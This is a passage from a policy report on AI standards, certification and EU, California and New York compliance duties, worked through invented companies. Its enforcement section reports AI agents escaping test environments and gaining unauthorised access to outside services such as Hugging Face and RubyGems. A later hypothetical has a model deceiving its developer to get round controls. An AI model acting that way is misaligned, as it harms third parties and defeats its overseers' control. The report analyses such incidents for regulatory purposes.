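The most common complaint about standards is that they take too long. ICC concedes that the work is often slow compared with AI itself, but says that new kinds of standard need time and can still adapt faster than regulation. Delay matters less for a management standard, since a procedure for reviewing complaints does not depend on the latest model. It matters more for test methods, because on current plans the technology will probably arrive well before the test standard. In the plans that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 collected in 2025, one group put a document on testing systems that continue to learn after release five or more years away. Another gave the same timeframe for a "potential AGI related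 topic", AGI being AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

ISO (2025) charges 159 Swiss francs for the 31-page ISO/IEC 42006. That is a trivial sum for a certifier, but a rejected applicant who wants to know what Pellam's auditor had to check must also pay it, and then pay again for 42001. AWS repeats ISO's explanation that sales help fund the writing of standards. That is a fair reason, but charging for these documents fits poorly with using them as public evidence.

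Critics also suspect that large companies dominate the drafting, because they can pay employees to spend years on it. Only national bodies have a formal vote, which limits what one company can block. A company has more influence earlier, in the working groups where individual experts write the text. ICC itself writes that smaller companies are often not involved in the process or even aware of it, and that some participants use standards projects to pursue policy or trade interests. Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation can see SC 42's documents as liaison organisations but cannot vote.

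The subcommittee's list of officers shows which countries lead its work but not which companies do, because it gives each officer's national body and not their employer. Of the 19 posts in 2025, the United States and Ireland had four each and Japan had three. China and South Africa had one each, although developing countries make up a third of the membership.

### Evidence on whether certification changes conduct

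Both AWS and Microsoft report follow-up audits without findings. A well-run company could get that result, but so could a company with an undemanding auditor, and an outsider can't tell the difference. Between its two audits, Microsoft added a structured method for identifying harms before release and sent riskier features to more senior reviewers. These are real changes in procedure, but Microsoft might have made them without seeking certification. Neither company's account compares its conduct with that of a similar company without a certificate, and AWS has been certified only since November 2024.

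Some of the marketing around 42001 gives reason for doubt. E Com Security Solutions, a consultancy, advertises that every client it has guided was certified at the first attempt, and that its service, from first assessment to audit support, typically takes two weeks. These sales claims may be exaggerated, but if the two-week figure is accurate, a second-stage auditor would have very few records from which to judge whether staff follow the new procedures.

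Older management standards have a longer record. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash analysed about 3,700 US facilities in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) and found that joining ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, improved their compliance with government regulations. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, which suggests that auditors' incentives matter a great deal. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked, the auditors reported more truthfully and the plants polluted less.

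Pellam would choose and pay its own certifier, as the plants in Gujarat normally did. The rules against consulting remove one source of pressure on the certifier, but not the pressure of being paid by the company it audits. The certifier's work is also harder to check than in Gujarat, where a second inspector could take readings from the same chimney. An accreditation body can observe an audit and review its files, but it has no comparable way to measure whether Pellam's risk assessment was good enough.

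## EN 18286 and proof of conformity under the EU AI Act

EN 18286:2026 is the quality management standard that the EU ordered for the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its legal effect from 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Guides that describe the standard as a draft, or as not yet cited, are out of date. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. A provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat it as meeting that requirement unless someone shows otherwise. Pellam has to prove everything else about its screener in some other way.

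### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set essential requirements and left the technical details to standards bodies. For AI, these bodies are CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, before the EU adopted the Act, and replaced the request in 2025 with one based on the final text. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025.

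In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They attend meetings and explain the law, but they don't vote or write the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Small Business Standards, an association that represents small companies and receives EU funding, chairs the working group responsible for EN 18286.

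EN 18286 was the first of the AI standards to reach public enquiry, on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. At this stage anyone can comment on a draft through a national standards body. The German body, DIN, accepted comments until 20 April 2026 (DIN, 2026). JTC 21's 17 partner and liaison organisations, including the European network of equality bodies, could also comment, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The national members normally vote after the enquiry. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, less than three months after the German enquiry closed. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July and gave its scope as any organisation that provides AI systems, in any sector.

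A published European standard has no special legal effect until the Commission cites it. For the AI Act, the Commission chose to review standards with its own staff, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, requirements should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible. Requirements should also concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. The last criterion is awkward for a quality management standard, which is largely about the company, although Article 17 itself regulates the provider's organisation. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can still object formally, and the Commission may have to restrict or withdraw the citation.

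### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

Using the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, would have been quicker, but the Commission assessed it against Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable because the two differ in their definition of risk and the purpose of the management system. ISO management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's objectives. The Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Suppose the screener wrongly rejects 200 nurses. Under the ISO definition, Pellam could record this mainly as a risk of losing hospital contracts, whereas the Act's definition covers the harm to the nurses. The difference is smaller than the definitions suggest, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to consider effects on individuals.

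BSI, Britain's national standards body, compared the two texts element by element (BSI, 2026). The first two columns below summarise its comparison, and the third applies it to Pellam.

| Article 17 requires | ISO/IEC 42001 offers | What Pellam might have to add |
|---|---|---|
| A compliance strategy that includes conformity assessment | Nothing equivalent | A rule for deciding when a new language model requires a new assessment |
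| Design, verification and validation for each AI system | Requirements for the process, with controls the company selects | Acceptance tests for the screener itself |
| Procedures for managing data | Controls the company selects | Checks on CV data that it cannot opt out of |
| Monitoring after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Regular data from employers on how the screener ranks people |
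| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing equivalent | A procedure for telling the authorities |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing equivalent | A person responsible for answering them |

BSI sells EN 18286 and so has an interest in stressing the gaps in 42001, but Article 17 does list the missing items. BSI presents the new standard as an addition to 42001, not a replacement, so Pellam could run one management system that meets both, reusing its complaints procedure and supplier checks.

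### What the presumption is worth

If Pellam follows EN 18286, a market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) presumes that Pellam's quality management is lawful. Pellam may design its own system instead, but it then has to explain how that system meets each part of Article 17. In its reply, the Commission calls companies that rely on cited standards "automatically deemed compliant". This is a little too strong, because an authority can still investigate and find that Pellam did not follow the standard. Under Article 82 of the Act, the authority can also order corrective action against a compliant system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

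The presumption does not cover Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for the system itself, such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The presumption follows from meeting the standard and does not require a certificate, so Pellam may assess itself. A certifier's opinion would only be further evidence.

The standard may matter less to small companies. The July amendment to the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, lets all small and medium-sized enterprises meet the quality management duty in a simplified way. Previously only microenterprises could do so.

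EN 18286 can be used outside the EU, but it does not have the same legal effect there. The UK's standards body, BSI, still belongs to CEN and CENELEC, and its *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) is the British edition of the same standard. A British supermarket could require it in a contract, but following it creates no presumption of conformity with British employment or data protection law.

### Pellam's route to the CE marking

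The first step is to classify the system. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk, but it doesn't exempt systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by their CVs very likely counts as profiling. As a Canadian company, Pellam also has to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who keeps its documents available for the authorities.

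Pellam then needs information from the developer of its language model. Under Article 25, the two companies must set out in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help Pellam will get. The exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. The amendment also lets authorities fine companies that breach the Article 25 duty, which gives a small customer like Pellam a better argument, though it may still struggle to negotiate with a frontier developer.

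Pellam must next prepare the technical documentation. Annex IV of the Act lists its contents, including the system's design, training and test data, known limits, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Pellam must also state which metrics it used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. The Act does not specify which of the two bias tests from the beginning of this report to use, so Pellam could document either, and the file would at least show which one. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must produce and notified bodies must accept.

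Pellam assesses the screener through internal control. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, and EN 18286 helps with this step. It compares the technical documentation with the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. It also confirms that how it designed the screener and how it will monitor it after sale match the documentation.

Pellam then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which identifies the system, names any harmonised standards it followed and states that Pellam alone is responsible for the declaration. Pellam must keep it for ten years. Article 47 requires a machine-readable version, so an authority elsewhere could process the declaration automatically, but the declaration gives the conclusion without the test data. Because Pellam sells software, it displays the CE marking digitally, for example on the login screen. The marking means that the provider declares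 conformity, and on a self-assessed system it does not show that anyone else has checked.

Finally, Pellam registers itself and the screener in an EU database before putting the product on the market. The entry includes the intended purpose, the countries of sale and a copy of the declaration. Entries for hiring systems are public, so an employer in Singapore can confirm that Pellam has made the claim. Pellam and its representative keep the technical documentation, which authorities can demand.

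### When a notified body has to take part

Of the high-risk uses in Annex III, only biometric ones can require a notified body. Under Article 43, a provider of remote biometric identification may choose internal control if it has applied harmonised standards, or specifications issued by the Commission, that cover the system's requirements. Otherwise it must use a notified body. EN 18286 does not cover those requirements, so providers do not yet have this choice in practice. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, can ask for access to training data and can run its own tests. Its certificate lasts at most four years.

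AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure for the product. If the product's law requires a notified body, that body checks the AI requirements as part of the same assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Under the amendment, a manufacturer can do this for a product with high-risk AI only if it has also applied standards or Commission specifications that cover all of the Act's system requirements. Manufacturers therefore can't use this option either while the AI standards are missing.

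Notified bodies also have to show that they understand the technology. The amendment adds 22 codes that describe what a body is competent to assess. Eleven are for product laws, three for kinds of biometric system and eight for technologies. A body that wants to assess a medical device built on a language model would need the codes for medical devices and generative AI. Notified bodies already working under product laws may assess AI for now if they have met certain criteria in the Act, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

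### How an assessor outside the EU can count

Article 39 applies only where the EU has an agreement with the assessor's country. The EU's mutual recognition agreements with countries such as Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States predate the AI Act and cover only named product sectors, such as radio equipment. No agreement appears to cover assessments under the Act yet. A Canadian developer of face-recognition software would therefore have to use a notified body in the EU, even if Toronto had a competent laboratory.

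That laboratory might still do part of the work as a subcontractor. Under Article 33, a notified body may subcontract specific tasks if the provider agrees. It must inform the authority that designated it and take full responsibility for the result. The subcontractor has to meet the requirements for notified bodies in Article 31, which include being established under the law of a member state. Read literally, this would exclude the laboratory in Toronto unless it had a European subsidiary. The drafters may have meant only the requirements on competence and independence, but a notified body would be wise to ask its authority before subcontracting.

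Pellam has a simpler option because it assesses itself. The Act does not say who must test a hiring system, so Pellam can include the Californian laboratory's bias report in its technical documentation without a treaty or accreditation. However, the report carries no presumption of conformity, and a European authority can reject it if, for instance, the laboratory used only American CVs.

The rules on sensitive data create another difficulty for foreign testers. The amended Act lets providers process data on matters such as ethnic origin or religion to detect bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, is not enough. One condition is that no other party receives or can access the data. Pellam could test its screener on applicants' real ethnic origin, but it seems unable to send those records to California for someone else to repeat the test. It could send the method, the results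 and perhaps a synthetic dataset. Sex does not count as sensitive data, so this restriction does not affect the comparison of men and women, though ordinary data protection law still applies.

### The new deadlines and the missing standards

The amendment postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were late and partly because member states had been slow to set up authorities and assessment systems.

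| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | The rules start for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and biometrics |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules start for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts |
| 2 August 2030 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, even if the system was on sale before the rules started |

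Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model went on sale. If Pellam launches version 4.2 in November 2027, it can sell that version to a new customer in 2029 without having done any of the steps above. But Pellam's supplier replaces the language model twice a year, and one of those changes could well be significant enough to end the exemption. A competitor that runs an old model on its own servers and never updates it could stay exempt for much longer, which gives providers a reason not to update their systems, an odd incentive for a safety law.

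In October 2026, European Parliament Research listed all the other requested standards as still in development. They cover topics such as risk management, datasets, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, which are most of what a buyer would want to know about a screener. The new dates do not depend on the standards, so Pellam may have to declare conformity in December 2027 relying only on EN 18286. It would then have to argue from the text of the Act that its tests are good enough, and 27 national authorities might not all agree.

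The Commission can write its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so and was considering guidance to fill the gaps, but it would reconsider if finished standards failed its review. For general-purpose models, it has not requested any standards and points developers to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

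### The dispute over who writes the standards

Once the Commission cites a standard, the standard becomes part of EU law, although private organisations wrote it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of participating consultants, and the minutes and working documents.

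The Commission replied that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with their own rules, and that industry expertise is essential. It argued that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would shut out companies that make AI systems. This is a fair reason to let those companies take part, but not to keep their names secret. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who use unofficial information from meetings must not reveal the identities or employers of other participants. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert.

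The Commission addressed industry dominance by citing a survey that JTC 21 began in March 2025, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts. Outsiders cannot examine the survey because it is on an internal platform. The Commission's summary omits how many independents are consultants with industry clients, which was one of the complainant's main concerns. A headcount also does not show who drafted which clauses.

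The legal argument depends on *Public.Resource.Org*, a March 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. By that reasoning, the public should now be able to get EN 18286 from the Commission for free, unlike ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission maintains that the judgment does not apply to drafts and minutes because they have no legal effect. It also says it must refuse access to them because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho read the judgment more cautiously. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter dated 30 April, she pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

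Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. Her decision, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve more of civil society. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make standards bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions, which an Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act on. Her office publicised the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

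The outcome could matter more for the unfinished standards than for EN 18286. If the people drafting the standards on data or accuracy favour one measure of bias, every company that wants the presumption of conformity will have a strong reason to adopt it. Under the present rules, a rejected applicant could read the final text but not find out which companies' employees had argued for that measure.

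## Safety frameworks and model reports under EU, California and New York rules

The developer that supplies Pellam's language model also has legal duties. The EU has no harmonised standards for it to follow, so it has to show compliance there mainly through documents it writes about its own safety work. California and New York require similar documents. Suppose the developer is Tarnhill, an invented San Francisco company with annual revenue of €2 billion. It trained its latest model with 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations and sells access to it in all three places.

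### Three sets of rules for one developer

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties. The delay to the high-risk rules that cover Pellam's screener does not directly affect the enforcement powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

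California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original text and replaced it with one close to California's, so summaries written in 2025 may describe rules that will never apply.

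| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or designation | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if group revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
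| Required contents | Safety and Security Framework, Model Report, model documentation | Frontier AI framework, transparency report for each model, summaries of risks from internal use | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts |
| Recipient | AI Office; customers receive part of the model documentation | The public; Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal use | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services for incidents, internal use and the ownership statement |
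| Published | Summaries of the framework and Model Report where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Framework and transparency report, with redactions | As in California, plus a list of developers that have filed the ownership statement |
| Incident deadline | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
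| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Tarnhill could face a European fine of up to €60 million, far more than California or New York could impose for a single violation. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue must also report incidents to both states, but neither law sets a penalty for failing to report.

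The state laws may not last in their present form. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order cannot undo a state law by itself; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Even without the state laws, Tarnhill would have to meet the European duties.

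### The documents under the Code

The Safety and Security Framework covers all of Tarnhill's models with systemic risk. It sets out which capabilities would require stronger safeguards, how Tarnhill tests for those capabilities and how it decides whether to go ahead with a model. Every signatory has to consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.

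The framework must also set out who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this part of the Code, which divides responsibility into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It adds a detailed checklist because providers most need clarification there.

Tarnhill writes a Model Report for each model and gives it to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. If Tarnhill has committed in its framework not to release a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, the report must describe the tests for that capability, give the results and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Tarnhill must update the report if it has reason to believe that this justification no longer holds.

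The Model Documentation Form is more descriptive, including details of the model's architecture, training data, computing power and energy use. It marks which items are for the AI Office, for national authorities or for companies that build on the model. The Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) commits signatories to keeping the documentation up to date and giving those companies the relevant parts. Pellam can use the parts it receives in the screener's technical file, but the form describes the model in general, so Pellam still has to run its own bias test.

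### When outsiders have to test the model

The Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions. A developer does not need independent evaluators if it has shown that its model is about as safe as another model, or if it could not find qualified ones after reasonable efforts. The first exception could cover a minor update to Tarnhill's model if Tarnhill can show that the update did not make the model more dangerous.

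The evaluators should get adequate access, for example to the model's internal activations, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that the Code requires "appropriate" access without defining the term, and that evaluators often get limited access and little time. "Independent experts tested the model" could therefore mean a month of testing on an unrestricted version or three days on the public one. A foreign authority would need to know which before giving the result much weight.

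Neither California nor New York requires outside testing. A large developer has to describe how it uses third parties, and each transparency report must state how far they were involved, which may be not at all. An earlier version of California's SB 53, shown in the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required an annual independent audit from 2030, with a summary for the state's attorney general. The legislature removed the audit requirement before passing the bill.

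### What a developer gains by signing

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm AKD, lists less administrative work and more legal certainty as the advantages of signing. The Commission and the member states endorsed the Code as adequate in August 2025, and the Commission must take a developer's commitments under it into account when setting a fine. Companies can also sign single chapters. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, while Meta refused to sign at all.

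Signing does not create a presumption of conformity or prove that a developer keeps its commitments. If Tarnhill signs and then releases a model without the evaluation it promised in its framework, it cannot use the signature as a defence.

### How the AI Office can check a claim

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Suppose Tarnhill claims in its Model Report that its model refused 99% of requests for help with nerve agents. The AI Office can ask for the prompts and the scoring rule, then run the test itself. An implementing regulation adopted on 20 July covers access through APIs, the interfaces that let outside software query a model (Sorainen, 2026). The regulation also covers the appointment of independent experts and lets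 the developer respond in writing to preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, the AI Office can examine the model itself and does not depend on Tarnhill for its income. The main doubt is whether it has enough staff. In July, the EU presented an enforcement team of 38 people (McNeil, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, 2026). According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain considers the planned staffing inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With a small team, the AI Office will probably have to accept most Model Reports as written and examine only a few closely.

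Outsiders can help the AI Office choose which ones. The office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Pellam could use the reporting channel if Tarnhill withheld its documentation.

Neither state has given its office comparable power to test a model. California relies partly on insiders to report violations. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. New York's act contains no whistleblower protection, according to Davis Polk's comparison of the two laws.

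### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 providers received them, according to a report linked in Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act, which covers evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security.

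The AI Office's requests followed several incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Both had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the requests but did not name the companies.

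A Commission spokesman warned on 11 September that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). All enforcement steps reported so far are requests for information. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Soares, calls such requests a necessary but insufficient first step.

The Commission and some lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers a model that a developer is still testing. The Commission says the duties apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. The lawyers point to the Act's exemption for research. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel describes the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. The Commission's reading would make Model Reports more reliable, since much of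 their evidence comes from tests before release. However, the power to withdraw a model from the market is of little use if the developer has never sold the model.

In another incident, OpenAI models escaped a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI had, however, notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack. The Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

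### Standards and equivalence clauses in the state laws

Both state laws require a large developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Neither law names any standards or grants a presumption of conformity for following them. Tarnhill could write that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and uses guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. This would help it meet the duty to describe its approach, but California would not have to accept the certificate as proof that Tarnhill manages catastrophic risk well.

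California also refers to standards in deciding whom its law covers. From 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". The department must consider thresholds in international standards and align with a federal definition where that fits the law's purpose. The legislature decides whether to follow the recommendations.

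Both laws have a narrow clause that allows compliance with another regime to count as compliance with their own rules. The state office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Tarnhill could then declare that it will follow the federal rules, and the state would treat it as compliant to the extent that it followed them. A breach of the federal rules would also violate state law. New York also requires a copy of each federal report at the same time as it goes to the federal authorities.

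Davis Polk, writing after the March amendment, found no federal standard for incident reporting that a state could designate. Neither clause covers frameworks or transparency reports. Both clauses also exclude foreign law, so a report to the AI Office could not replace one to California, even if it were filed sooner and contained more information. The states don't accept each other's reports either.

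Officials can still share incident reports. California's law lists the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as possible recipients. New York may send reports to "other governmental entities", which does not clearly exclude foreign authorities. The AI Office might therefore receive a report from New York, but Tarnhill would still have to file its own in Brussels.

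### Which passages can serve all three regimes

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer. The text draws mainly on the EU Code, and secondarily on SB 53 and on what existing company policies have in common. Much of such a text can be used unchanged in the EU, California and New York. Tarnhill needs to describe only once how it protects model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), how it tests whether a model could help with biological weapons, and who can stop a release.

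New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle these matters, while California requires them to describe their approach. A text detailed enough for New York should therefore also satisfy California. Davis Polk advises companies to reuse their California compliance work in New York.

A developer can also use one transparency report for California and New York, since both states accept the required information as part of a larger document, such as the system card it publishes with a new model. Tarnhill can put the release date, intended uses and risk assessments in one system card and give the AI Office a fuller Model Report based on the same tests.

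Separate text is necessary where the definitions of risk differ. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

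Suppose a criminal gang uses Tarnhill's model to attack hospitals and directs every step itself. The Code's cyberattack category covers this risk. The state definition apparently does not, because people supervised the attack and it involved no weapon of mass destruction. Large-scale manipulation of voters is also a risk under the Code but fits none of the states' three routes.

Companies' own frameworks have differed on whether to cover manipulation. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. Google's framework was therefore closer to what the EU Code requires. A company using OpenAI's list would have had to address manipulation elsewhere.

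Incident reports are harder to share because the regimes define incidents differently. If Tarnhill's model escaped a test and copied files from another company's server, causing no injuries and only modest losses, this could be a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, and Tarnhill would have to report it within five days. In California and New York, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm generally has to reach the catastrophic threshold. Tarnhill would have to report to the states only if the model had deceived the company to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

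California and New York cover internal use more clearly than the EU does. Large developers must send both states summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, normally every three months. A developer could therefore be clearly required to tell California about the risks of an unreleased model without having to report that the same model had broken into someone else's server.

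### The case for one common filing

A common filing would save Tarnhill some legal work. More importantly, if Tarnhill reported the same test under the same heading everywhere, officials in Brussels and Sacramento could compare the results and notice if one version left out an unfavourable number. Both state legislatures found that developers' voluntary disclosures were not consistent enough and called for "standardized" ones, yet neither law prescribes a template for frameworks. New York's office has the power to make further rules and could plausibly use it to recommend the Code's headings.

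Critics of harmonisation fear that a common document would contain only what every regime already requires. Such a document would leave out mandatory external evaluators and coverage of manipulation and human-directed cyberattacks, which are some of the most useful parts of the European filing. The fear is reasonable if the three governments negotiate a shared minimum, but less so if developers start from the most demanding text, as METR did. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety chapter could shape expectations worldwide as a minimum standard.

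However, the state laws give developers a reason not to start from the European text. In both states, a large developer can be penalized for breaking promises in its own framework, even those the law did not require. If Tarnhill used its European framework in California and then skipped an external evaluation it had promised, it could be liable even though California law does not require one. A cautious lawyer would advise a shorter framework for the states. Anthropic has kept two documents since December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, though it may have had other reasons for separating them.

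A shared core with regional annexes seems the best compromise. The core would describe test methods, results and security measures and name the people responsible, and each annex would apply one region's definitions and deadlines. Tarnhill could then put its promise to use external evaluators in its European annex, where the AI Office can enforce it, without exposing itself to penalties in California. But Californians would lose a legal means of holding Tarnhill to it.

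## NIST frameworks, crosswalks and machine-readable evidence

A shared core for Tarnhill's filings would need headings and test methods that officials in several countries understand the same way. NIST publishes free guidance that could supply many of them. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST does not certify companies that follow it. The guidance has influence abroad mostly because other organisations refer to it in their own documents.

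### How voluntary guidance becomes a reference

NIST's best-known document is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary resource for organisations managing AI risks, which Congress directed it to produce in 2020 and which it issued in January 2023. *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*, an article by the privacy think tank FPF, describes the AI RMF's four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the system's purpose and possible effects, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers the response to the risks found. Each function contains numbered outcomes. Under Measure 2.11, an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results, but the framework sets no threshold the results must meet.

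A profile adapts a NIST framework to one technology or sector. The Generative AI Profile suggests actions for risks that generative AI creates or increases. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), so far a preliminary draft, adapts NIST's older cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated in September 2026, lists a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

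Other bodies map their own documents to the framework in tables called crosswalks. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists crosswalks to Singapore's AI Verify, a Korean guidebook on trustworthy AI, Japan's AI guidelines for business and several ISO/IEC standards. NIST wrote some of these, Japan's safety institute and a Korean standards body supplied others, and Microsoft supplied the one for ISO/IEC 42001.

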